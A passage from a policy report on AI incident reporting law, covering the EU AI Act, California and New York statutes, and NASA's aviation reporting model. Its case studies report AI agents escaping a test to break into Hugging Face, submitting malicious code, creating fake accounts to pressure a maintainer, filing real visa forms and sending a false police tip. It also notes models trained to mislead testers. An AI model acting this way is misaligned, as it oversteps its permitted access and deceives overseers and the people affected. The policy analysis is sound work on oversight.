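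Such a regulator would also have to decide what counts as safe. A year earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute had made who decides this one of its five tests for a British AI bill. It wanted AI to come into line with sectors such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The comparison is fair for the power to set release conditions, since a drug company can't overrule the medicines regulator. But regulators can test a medicine for its stated use, while a general-purpose model may be put to uses that nobody considered before its release. An AI regulator would therefore depend more on reports made after release.

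### The American reporting hub

The best-known US proposal for a central body to collect reports would give it no enforcement powers. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a January 2025 memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto asks Congress to set up a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. The memo builds on a fuller version of the proposal in *Message Incoming*, published in June 2024 by Croxton, Robusto and colleagues.

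NIST, the standards agency, would run the hub. It already has AI specialists and maintains the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws in software. It also works closely with technology companies without regulating them, so Robusto expects them to be more willing to report to it. Croxton and colleagues considered placing the hub at the cybersecurity agency CISA, but doubted it had the expertise to deal with algorithmic discrimination or chemical and biological threats.

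Developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by an AI system could all report. The hub would accept both incidents and hazards, as the OECD defines them, so a developer could report a dangerous capability before anybody had misused it. The form would have room for many details but require very few, and reporters could choose to give their names only to the hub's staff. Robusto also recommends legal protection for employees against retaliation, since anonymity may not protect an employee if only four people knew about the fault.

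The staff could follow up credible threats and share them with the heads of the departments of commerce, homeland security and defence. NIST's experts would analyse the reports, sort them by type and use the results to write standards and guidance. Croxton and colleagues put the cost at $10–25 million a year, and compare this with a 2024 budget of $73.9 million for the mandatory American scheme for cyber incidents in critical infrastructure.

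They also suggest a reward for taking part. An organisation that reports could see other reports earlier or in more detail, but only if it lets the hub share an anonymous, redacted version of its own. A developer that has just found a new way of tricking its model might agree to this to learn what its competitors have found.

Croxton and colleagues also say that voluntary reporting earns companies favour with enforcement agencies. This incentive is less convincing, because an agency can't favour a company whose name it doesn't know. They add that staff might pass reports to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, while taking steps to limit retribution. A company's lawyer would want to know what those steps were before agreeing to send a report.

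In September 2024, a House committee approved a bill that would require a study of how to establish an incident database. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a later, much stricter bill. Under it, the Department of Commerce would handle incident reports and could fine violators up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. If an incident posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

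### Institute, ministry or regulator

These proposals put the central body in three different places, and the choice affects what it could do with a report.

If the institute received the reports, the people best able to reproduce a fault would read about it first. They could compare it with their own tests of the same model and might know within hours whether they had seen the behaviour before. The American hub is close to this, since NIST is a technical agency with no enforcement role. But the institute would have to take people away from testing to answer complaints about exam marking and tenant screening. It would also have a conflict of interest. When a model it has tested causes harm, the report may show that its tests missed something, so it would be better for somebody else to decide how serious the incident was.

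A ministry is the quickest place to start because it can set up a small team without waiting for a new law, as Shaffer Shane proposed. It can also call other departments together in an emergency and, with legislation, could impose penalties, as the Department of Commerce would under the American bill. However, ministers would have reasons to delay bad news. A government that uses AI to decide on benefits would be collecting reports about its own failures, and the same ministers may be trying to attract AI companies to the country. It is also unclear who would keep a ministry's powers in check. Smith complains that the British amendment would give the government very broad discretion after very little scrutiny, because ministers introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments.

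A new regulator could demand logs, order repairs and keep some independence from ministers. It is the only one of the three options designed to close the gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute describes. But it would take the longest to create and would compete with the AI Security Institute for the same few experts.

Its powers might not reach far abroad, either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could threaten to keep a model off the British market, but carrying out the threat would also harm the UK. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping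 New AI Security Plans* that the Trump administration had for a time barred testing bodies outside the United States from seeing the newest models. A developer might therefore be unable to obey a British order, even if it wanted to, because a foreign government forbids it.

A team inside the government seems a sensible place for Britain to start, with the institute analysing the difficult cases. The team could begin work soon, and its records would show how often a known fault went unrepaired because nobody had the power to order a repair. That number would be the best evidence for or against creating a new regulator.

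### Objections to a central body

Supporters of sector regulators would say that a central body is too far from the industries concerned. Its staff would include people like the language model specialist in the last section, who failed to recognise the beamforming fault. Shaffer Shane's plan largely avoids this problem, because regulators continue to receive their own industries' reports and the central body starts with incidents that no regulator covers. However, the plan gives up the idea that the central body should always hear first, since it would learn of the mobile mast fault only after the regulator, even though it would be the first to hear about the companion chatbot.

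Firms may also have to report the same incident twice. Croxton and colleagues accept that their hub would overlap with existing schemes for reporting software flaws, and propose importing those schemes' records so that nobody has to retype them. A hospital could send one form to its regulator, which would forward a copy to the hub.

Some overlap is useful because it allows an estimate of how many incidents nobody reported. Biologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose the central body has 60 reports of a certain failure, the sector regulators have 50, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The regulators' list therefore includes a third of the central body's cases. If it also includes a third of all cases, there were about 150 in total. The two lists contain 90 different cases, so about 60 went unreported. The estimate assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other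 to be on the second. Serious or widely publicised cases probably reach both, so the true number of unreported incidents is probably higher.

A single collection of sensitive reports would attract thieves and spies. Croxton and colleagues would let only government agencies see the sensitive details of AI systems, and Robusto wants Congress to write strict security and confidentiality guarantees into law.

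The hardest objection to answer is that developers, who currently let the AI safety institute test their models voluntarily, may become more guarded if it can punish them for what it finds. Giving enforcement to a separate regulator would allow the institute to remain an evaluator, but developers would know that its findings could still lead to an order from that regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal is intended to connect tests to enforcement, and its answer to lost goodwill is the power to compel access. This would give testers access to the model, but probably not to an engineer's informal advice about where to look.

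A central body also can't do much about incidents that nobody has noticed. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would have to come with better monitoring of agents as they run. An OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the incident took months to detect and disclose. Baker's company sells security software and stands to gain from more monitoring, but the example supports her point.

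## A legal duty to report: which events, to whom and how fast

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month after learning of the Medicare incident to tell the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. After Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to go public, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

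OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Companies often want to know exactly what happened before they admit anything, and a legal deadline stops them from delaying a report for that reason.

A developer that voluntarily reports a problem suffers most of the resulting damage, in bad press and possible lawsuits, while much of the benefit goes to competitors whose models have the same weakness. If only one of five developers reports its agents' break-ins, it will look like the most dangerous, even though the others may simply not be reporting theirs. A duty that covers all five removes this disadvantage. It also makes a lack of reports easier to interpret, because a developer that files none has either had no incidents or broken the law.

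Voluntary commitments had not filled the gap. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found no information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI did describe internal plans for responding to incidents, which is different from committing to report them to a government.

A report is also more useful if the recipient can order a remedy. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) lists timely corrective measures as one purpose of reporting. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the EU's AI Act gives the authority that receives a report about a high-risk system seven days to take appropriate measures, which may include a product recall. If a model deletes files, the British institute can only warn people about it.

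### The EU's two duties

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a school place, and those that keep a regulated product safe. Both duties concern a "serious incident", which means one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
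- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) of a high-risk system must report an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. For AI that banks use in their financial services, this authority is normally the financial supervisor, so the sector regulator still receives the report.

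The developer must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline depends on the harm and is counted from the day the developer learns of the incident. Suppose an AI system that balances an electricity grid fails on 1 March and its developer finds out on 3 March. If the failure seriously and irreversibly disrupted the power supply, the developer must report within two days, by 5 March. The same limit applies to a "widespread infringement". If somebody died but the power supply was not disrupted, the limit is ten days, or 13 March. For other serious incidents it is fifteen days, or 18 March.

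The first report may be incomplete. The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. The national authority immediately notifies the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not the authority has taken action.

Article 73 has special rules for sectors with their own reporting laws. If the hospital tool that left out a penicillin allergy counts as a medical device, its developer would report the patient's illness under the EU's medical device laws and use Article 73 only for a breach of fundamental rights. A similar rule covers developers of other high-risk systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law. This spares firms from reporting the same harm twice, but the authorities responsible for AI may not hear about a patient harmed by a faulty model unless the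 health regulator passes the case on.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, sends some reports straight to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has sole charge of systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include regulated products, the police and some financial services.

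In these cases the European Union requires the AI Office to pass the relevant information promptly to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. If an American company with a representative in Ireland sells a hiring tool that discriminates against applicants in Poland, the AI Office must tell the Irish authority, but this rule doesn't require it to tell the Polish one.

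The duty for the most capable general-purpose models is much shorter. The European Union's *Article 55* tells their developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, companies that sign the code must:

- report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity;
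- send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that;
- look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them;
- keep the records for at least five years.

The Commission has published a form for these reports and clarified that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

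Only the duty for general-purpose models has much practical effect yet. It began in August 2025, and enforcement started a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Article 73 will apply to almost nothing until the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start, in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for regulated products.

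The authorities that will receive reports also need the time. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the changes in mid-2026, several countries had not yet appointed theirs, and the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

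- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.
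- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

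The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports. The Office must review the developers' reports and may review the public's.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office and the state's Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. But SB 53 does not require them to pass on any individual report, so one about a model that many banks use might never reach a banking regulator. The Office only has to send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised,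 combined information about the incidents, starting in 2027.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also send the Office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries can arrive before anything has gone wrong. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies, and far less for the largest.

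New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta note that it cuts the deadline to 72 hours but uses essentially California's definition, and that an Illinois law will do the same. New York has also created an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law, according to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026).

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | When it applies |
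|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | The same kinds of serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
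| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if lives are at risk | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California | DIGIT | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |

None of these laws requires the first report to go to a body that only tests and advises. The nearest equivalent is the AI Office, which has technical staff but also enforces the law. An AI safety institute elsewhere could copy the deadlines and definitions, but it would need its own arrangement to see the reports.

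### Four incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident the same month and notified the AI Office. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

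Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell the EU about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it arguably fell outside the definition of a serious incident, because nobody died or was injured and the attack caused no serious damage to property, infrastructure or rights. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

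The notification did at least give the EU a basis for inquiry. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and, according to Fischer and Presta, opened an investigation. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

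American states had to use other laws to seek evidence. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August asking it to preserve its records, because it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. California's Attorney General issued a subpoena on 30 September. The state could therefore demand evidence without a report under SB 53, but it did so more than two months after the incident became public. If OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, the attorneys general might not have known to request evidence.

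Also in July, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted, so the incident seems to fall outside the EU's definition. It also seems to fall outside California's, because the model deceived the maintainer and not its own developer. A law that puts the reporting duty on developers is hard to apply here, because a government body was running the test. A country that wants its institute to receive incident reports therefore also has to decide who should receive reports about incidents involving the institute itself.

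Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, up to five months after the first applications. None of the laws in the table seems to have required it to do so.

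In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The 72-hour rule would not have helped them, because a single false tip is far from a critical safety incident. Even if it had been one, the report would have gone to a state agency, not to the police department that had to deal with the tip.

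In October the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. No US federal law clearly backs the demand, so a company that ignored it might face political trouble but no obvious penalty.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

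The Philadelphia case also shows a weakness in all these laws. The fixed deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that finds out late can still report on time.

Suppose a developer reviews its agents' logs every 90 days, and incidents are equally likely to happen on any day. It will take an average of 45 days to notice an incident. The authority may wait an average of 60 days from the event under a 15-day deadline, or 48 days under New York's 72-hour deadline, a difference of 12 days. Reviewing the logs every week instead would cut the average time to notice an incident to 3.5 days, a reduction of more than 41 days.

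A law that tightens only the reporting deadline could discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a developer with excellent monitoring will find many and have to report them all promptly, while a careless competitor will find few. The EU's Code of Practice addresses part of this problem by making companies search outside sources for incidents. A rule on how often they must check their own logs would probably help more.

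### GovAI's seven recommendations

Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the firms their agents had broken into, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The brief recommends seven changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules:

1. **Include near misses.** This would matter most in the four cases above, since none of them clearly caused the kind of harm that the laws describe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* similarly counts near misses as incidents.
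2. **Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.** The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both came out of a developer's own tests. A law that covered only released products would have missed them.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident, but the investigation was voluntary and limited, and left important questions open. The EU's rules do not require one either.
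4. **Make it easier to tell which agent did something.** A police officer reading an online tip has no way of knowing that an AI agent wrote it, let alone whose agent it was.
5. **Specify what data developers must preserve.** Investigators can't reconstruct an agent's actions if the developer has deleted the logs.
6. **Try out a safe harbour,** which would limit the penalties for companies that report early and candidly.
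7. **Make developers plan how to fix failures,** check that they have carried out the plan, and share the lessons across the industry.

Extending the reporting duty to near misses and internal testing should come first, because the other changes help only once somebody knows about the incident. But it is also the change most likely to overwhelm the recipient with reports.

### The cost of too many reports

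Dempsey cites an account in which the recent misbehaviour of frontier models involved tens of thousands of incidents. If a near-miss rule produced 20,000 reports a year and an analyst needed half an hour to read each one, the reading would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff, which is affordable. But if each report then needed two weeks of specialist work, as in the earlier example of the central body, they would occupy more than 800 people.

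Somebody therefore has to pick out the reports that deserve an investigation, which is hard even for good analysts. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 reports reveal a serious danger, and the analysts recognise 90% of these but wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They will flag 18 serious cases and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged report in 57 will be serious. The other two serious cases will be archived without a specialist reading them.

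Avoiding a flood of reports is a good reason to set a threshold, but California's is far too high. It excluded every known agent break-in of 2026, so the state got none of the reports it needed. Kara's proposal also includes some filtering, since only sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation.

A better rule might divide near misses by what the model did. A developer would have a few days to report any case where its model entered an outsider's systems without permission, or sent an outsider false, malicious or unauthorised material. All four incidents above would qualify. The developer would report other near misses, such as a model that tried to leave its test environment and failed, as counts and short descriptions every quarter. California already has a confidential route for quarterly risk summaries that could include these reports. *Designing Incident Reporting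 Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. Such channels would let an engineer flag a strange case without waiting for the quarterly report.

Under such a rule, an agent that nearly disabled a hospital's computers without leaving its authorised area would still appear only in the quarterly summary. The recipient would therefore need to read those summaries closely and be free to ask for the full file.

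### Beyond the frontier developers

Matias and Zhang make a different objection, that laws like RAISE cover too few companies. Both New York and California define a frontier model largely by the resources used to train it. But how much harm an agent can do also depends on how freely it acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on these features instead.

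Matias and Zhang are especially worried about open-weight models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released one, the model's developer would probably see nothing, because the model would not be running on its servers. A reporting duty that covered only the developer would then produce no report. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and deploy agents.

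They also warn that RAISE gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that training can reward a model for misleading its testers and investigators. Their remedies include common standards for reports, less burdensome ways to file them, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. An agent's own account of what went wrong would be weak evidence anyway, which is another reason to preserve its logs.

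Wider coverage would make the volume of reports even harder to handle. Matias and Zhang note that by early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Asking every maker to report every near miss would be unworkable, and many makers are too small to have anyone who could write the report. It makes more sense to give frontier developers a broad duty that includes near misses, and everyone else a narrow one that covers only actual harm.

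The EU's law comes closest to this, although its duty for frontier developers does not clearly extend to near misses. Article 73 applies to the developer of a high-risk system, however small the company and whichever model it uses. From December 2027 it would cover the earlier example of a hiring tool that rejects older applicants, even if no sector regulator took responsibility for recruitment. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, so Article 73 might not cover a shopping agent that emptied a customer's bank account.

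## The case for confidential reports kept apart from enforcement

A law can make a company report that its shopping agent emptied a customer's bank account, but it is much less likely to reveal that an engineer skipped a test because the product was due to launch the next morning. The engineer has little reason to write this down for an authority that could fine her employer, and if she did, the company's lawyers would probably take it out. Other companies most need to hear about the skipped test because their engineers face similar deadlines.

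Supporters of confidential reporting argue that learning from mistakes and punishing them should be left to separate bodies. People describe their mistakes candidly only if they believe nobody will use the description against them, and such a promise is hard to believe from the authority that issues the fines. Their main example is American aviation, where pilots have reported their own errors to NASA, the space agency, for 50 years.

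### How pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

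The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon decided that NASA should receive the reports instead. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. NASA can do neither, and it had researchers who studied human error. It opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 with funding from the FAA. The FAA explains in the programme's governing document, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), that giving NASA the raw reports protects the people in them and so brings in more information.

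Anyone can file a report, including controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. The FAA document and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens next:

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A section at the top, the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details, and NASA stamps it with the date.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen the report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the national accident investigators. These reports still have the names on them.
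3. If a report describes a hazard that somebody should fix, the analysts remove the identifying details and alert an organisation that can fix it.
4. They combine reports of the same event into one record, and may phone a reporter to clear up a point.
5. They delete everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved, and return the strip to the reporter without keeping a copy.
6. They classify the most useful reports, add them to a public database and destroy the originals.

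After NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter, nobody at NASA can reveal who sent the report, even under pressure, and the reporter has dated proof of filing it. In 2021 the FAA stated that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but people often do. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge.

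### What a report protects a pilot from

The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish the people involved, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still investigate and rule that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
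- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she noticed it or should have noticed it.

For example, a pilot misreads a chart and flies at the wrong altitude, and a controller tells the FAA. If the pilot reported the error to NASA in time, she can produce her strip and keep her licence, although the FAA may still record a violation. The strip would not help her if she had flown low on purpose. She must still file any other report that the rules require.

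### How many people use it

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. According to NASA, it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one alert for every 250 reports.

In its *Supporting Statement*, filed in September 2025, NASA expected up to 126,000 reports a year. Airlines forward about 85% of them electronically from their internal systems, so pilots don't have to write the same account twice. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report.

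These figures show that people trust the system enough to use it. They don't show how many crashes it has prevented, which NASA accepts can't be known. They also can't show how common an error is, because reporting is voluntary and, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database.

### The institute in NASA's place

In an AI version of this system, the AI safety institute would take NASA's place and the sector regulators would take the FAA's. The nurse who noticed that an AI summary had left out a penicillin allergy might also know that her ward had stopped checking the summaries against the full notes. She would be more likely to admit this to the institute than to the health regulator.

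The institute's staff could phone her to ask which version of the tool she was using and how long the notes were. They could then try to reproduce the fault, remove her name and the hospital's, and warn the regulator that this version drops allergies from long documents and that busy staff stop checking for them. The regulator could write to every hospital that uses the tool, without knowing where the near miss happened.

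The institute suits this role because it has technical experts and usually can't fine anyone, but it could promise only secrecy. In aviation, the FAA makes the promise not to punish. Several authorities would have to make it in the nurse's case, because the health regulator, the data protection authority and the body that licenses nurses might each have a reason to act. If one of them refused to join, she might stay silent.

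The institute would also find it harder than NASA does to destroy the original reports. A pilot's account usually contains most of the lesson, so NASA can discard the rest. The institute may need the exact inputs and logs to understand a fault in a model, and may need them again a year later when it has a better test. It could store a cleaned copy, but the nurse would have to trust the institute's security for much longer than a pilot has to trust NASA's.

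### Where AI differs from aviation

Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so a report can name the aircraft without identifying the airline, but a frontier AI model has only one developer. A report that an unreleased model deceived its testers could have come from only a handful of companies, and perhaps a dozen people at each. Leaving out all details of the model would protect the person reporting, but nobody could check the fault.

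Deployers have much less reason to fear being identified from a report, since thousands of hospitals may use the same model. Confidential reporting should therefore work better for deployers than for developers. This is unfortunate because outsiders are least likely to discover failures inside a developer.

NASA's reporters are also individuals, even when an airline forwards their reports. A pilot mainly wants to keep a licence, while a company has to think about lawsuits, investors and competitors. Some of the FAA's conditions would not suit a company. A careful pilot can go five years without a violation, but a developer whose model handles millions of conversations a day probably can't. It might be fairer to deny protection to a company that lets the same fault happen twice.

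"Inadvertent" would also need a new definition. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems may have planned the break-in over many steps, although nobody at the developer wanted it to. The test would have to be what the developer's staff intended and knew, because otherwise the most worrying incidents would never qualify.

The aviation system is least suited to reports of deliberate misuse. A developer that catches a customer planning an attack is reporting somebody else's crime, and NASA would pass on such a report with the names included. An AI institute should also pass on the customer's name, but it could still protect the developer's account of why its safeguards failed. NASA can help pilots by publishing a description of a confusing runway marking, but the institute would have to be more careful about what it published, because describing a way around a model's safeguards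 helps criminals.

### Evidence from nine industries

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim use seven features to describe each of the incident reporting systems they studied in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table lists these features for the aviation system.

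| Feature | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or holding somebody accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Anything short of an accident |
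| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone, a trusted few, or only the reporter | NASA, until it returns the strip |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database |

Wei and Heim found few reporting systems meant for both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually require opposite designs. Regulators generally run the mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers run the non-punitive ones. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make the regulators themselves look bad.

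Researchers found that fear of exposure is a main reason individuals don't report, and that some remain afraid even when the system is anonymous. Secrecy also affects which kinds of incident people will report. But anonymous reports can be less reliable, and investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions. When the law requires companies to report, the authority usually knows who they are.

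The case for separating reports from punishment is strongest for near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. Researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. The legal reporting duties in the EU and California mostly exclude near misses, so a confidential channel could collect these reports without weakening either law.

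Punishment can also work, though. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. The likely reason is that companies took more care. Mandatory reporting can also produce many reports. By one estimate, manufacturers who are legally required to report file 90% of the reports in the main American database for problems with medicines and medical devices.

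The rail industry is the best example of why simply copying the aviation system may not work. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, with similar promises, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. In its 2025 filing, NASA expected about 4,000 rail reports a year and also put the system's cost at about $3 million, or about $750 a report.

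One difference may be that the rail system depends on agreements between the rail regulator and each company, whereas any pilot can report to NASA without the airline's agreement. An AI institute should therefore accept reports from employees even if their company has not signed up. Even so, Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would support the system as airlines do. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no trade unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

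### Combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

The idea of combining several kinds of reporting for AI goes back to March 2024, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a proposal by Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Their system has three parts:

- **Mandatory reporting.** Organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
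- **Voluntary reporting.** Individuals and groups can report incidents that the law does not cover, to a government agency or a professional body.
- **Citizen reporting.** Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups can report what they see.

Dixon and Frase argue that none of these is enough alone. American healthcare relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In cybersecurity, the US government moved from voluntary standards towards legal duties. The two main public databases of AI incidents had gaps because they relied on press reports.

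They propose that one national authority set minimum requirements for reports, which each agency could adapt to its own field. They also want an independent agency to investigate the root causes of major AI incidents, as transport safety boards do after crashes.

The reporting channels could work together in the case of the hospital tool, because the people using them would each see a different part of the same fault. If a patient fell ill, the developer would have to tell the regulator. If a nurse caught the mistake in time, she could tell the institute in confidence. If a patient's daughter noticed that the summary was wrong, she could report it on a public form without knowing which company had made the tool.

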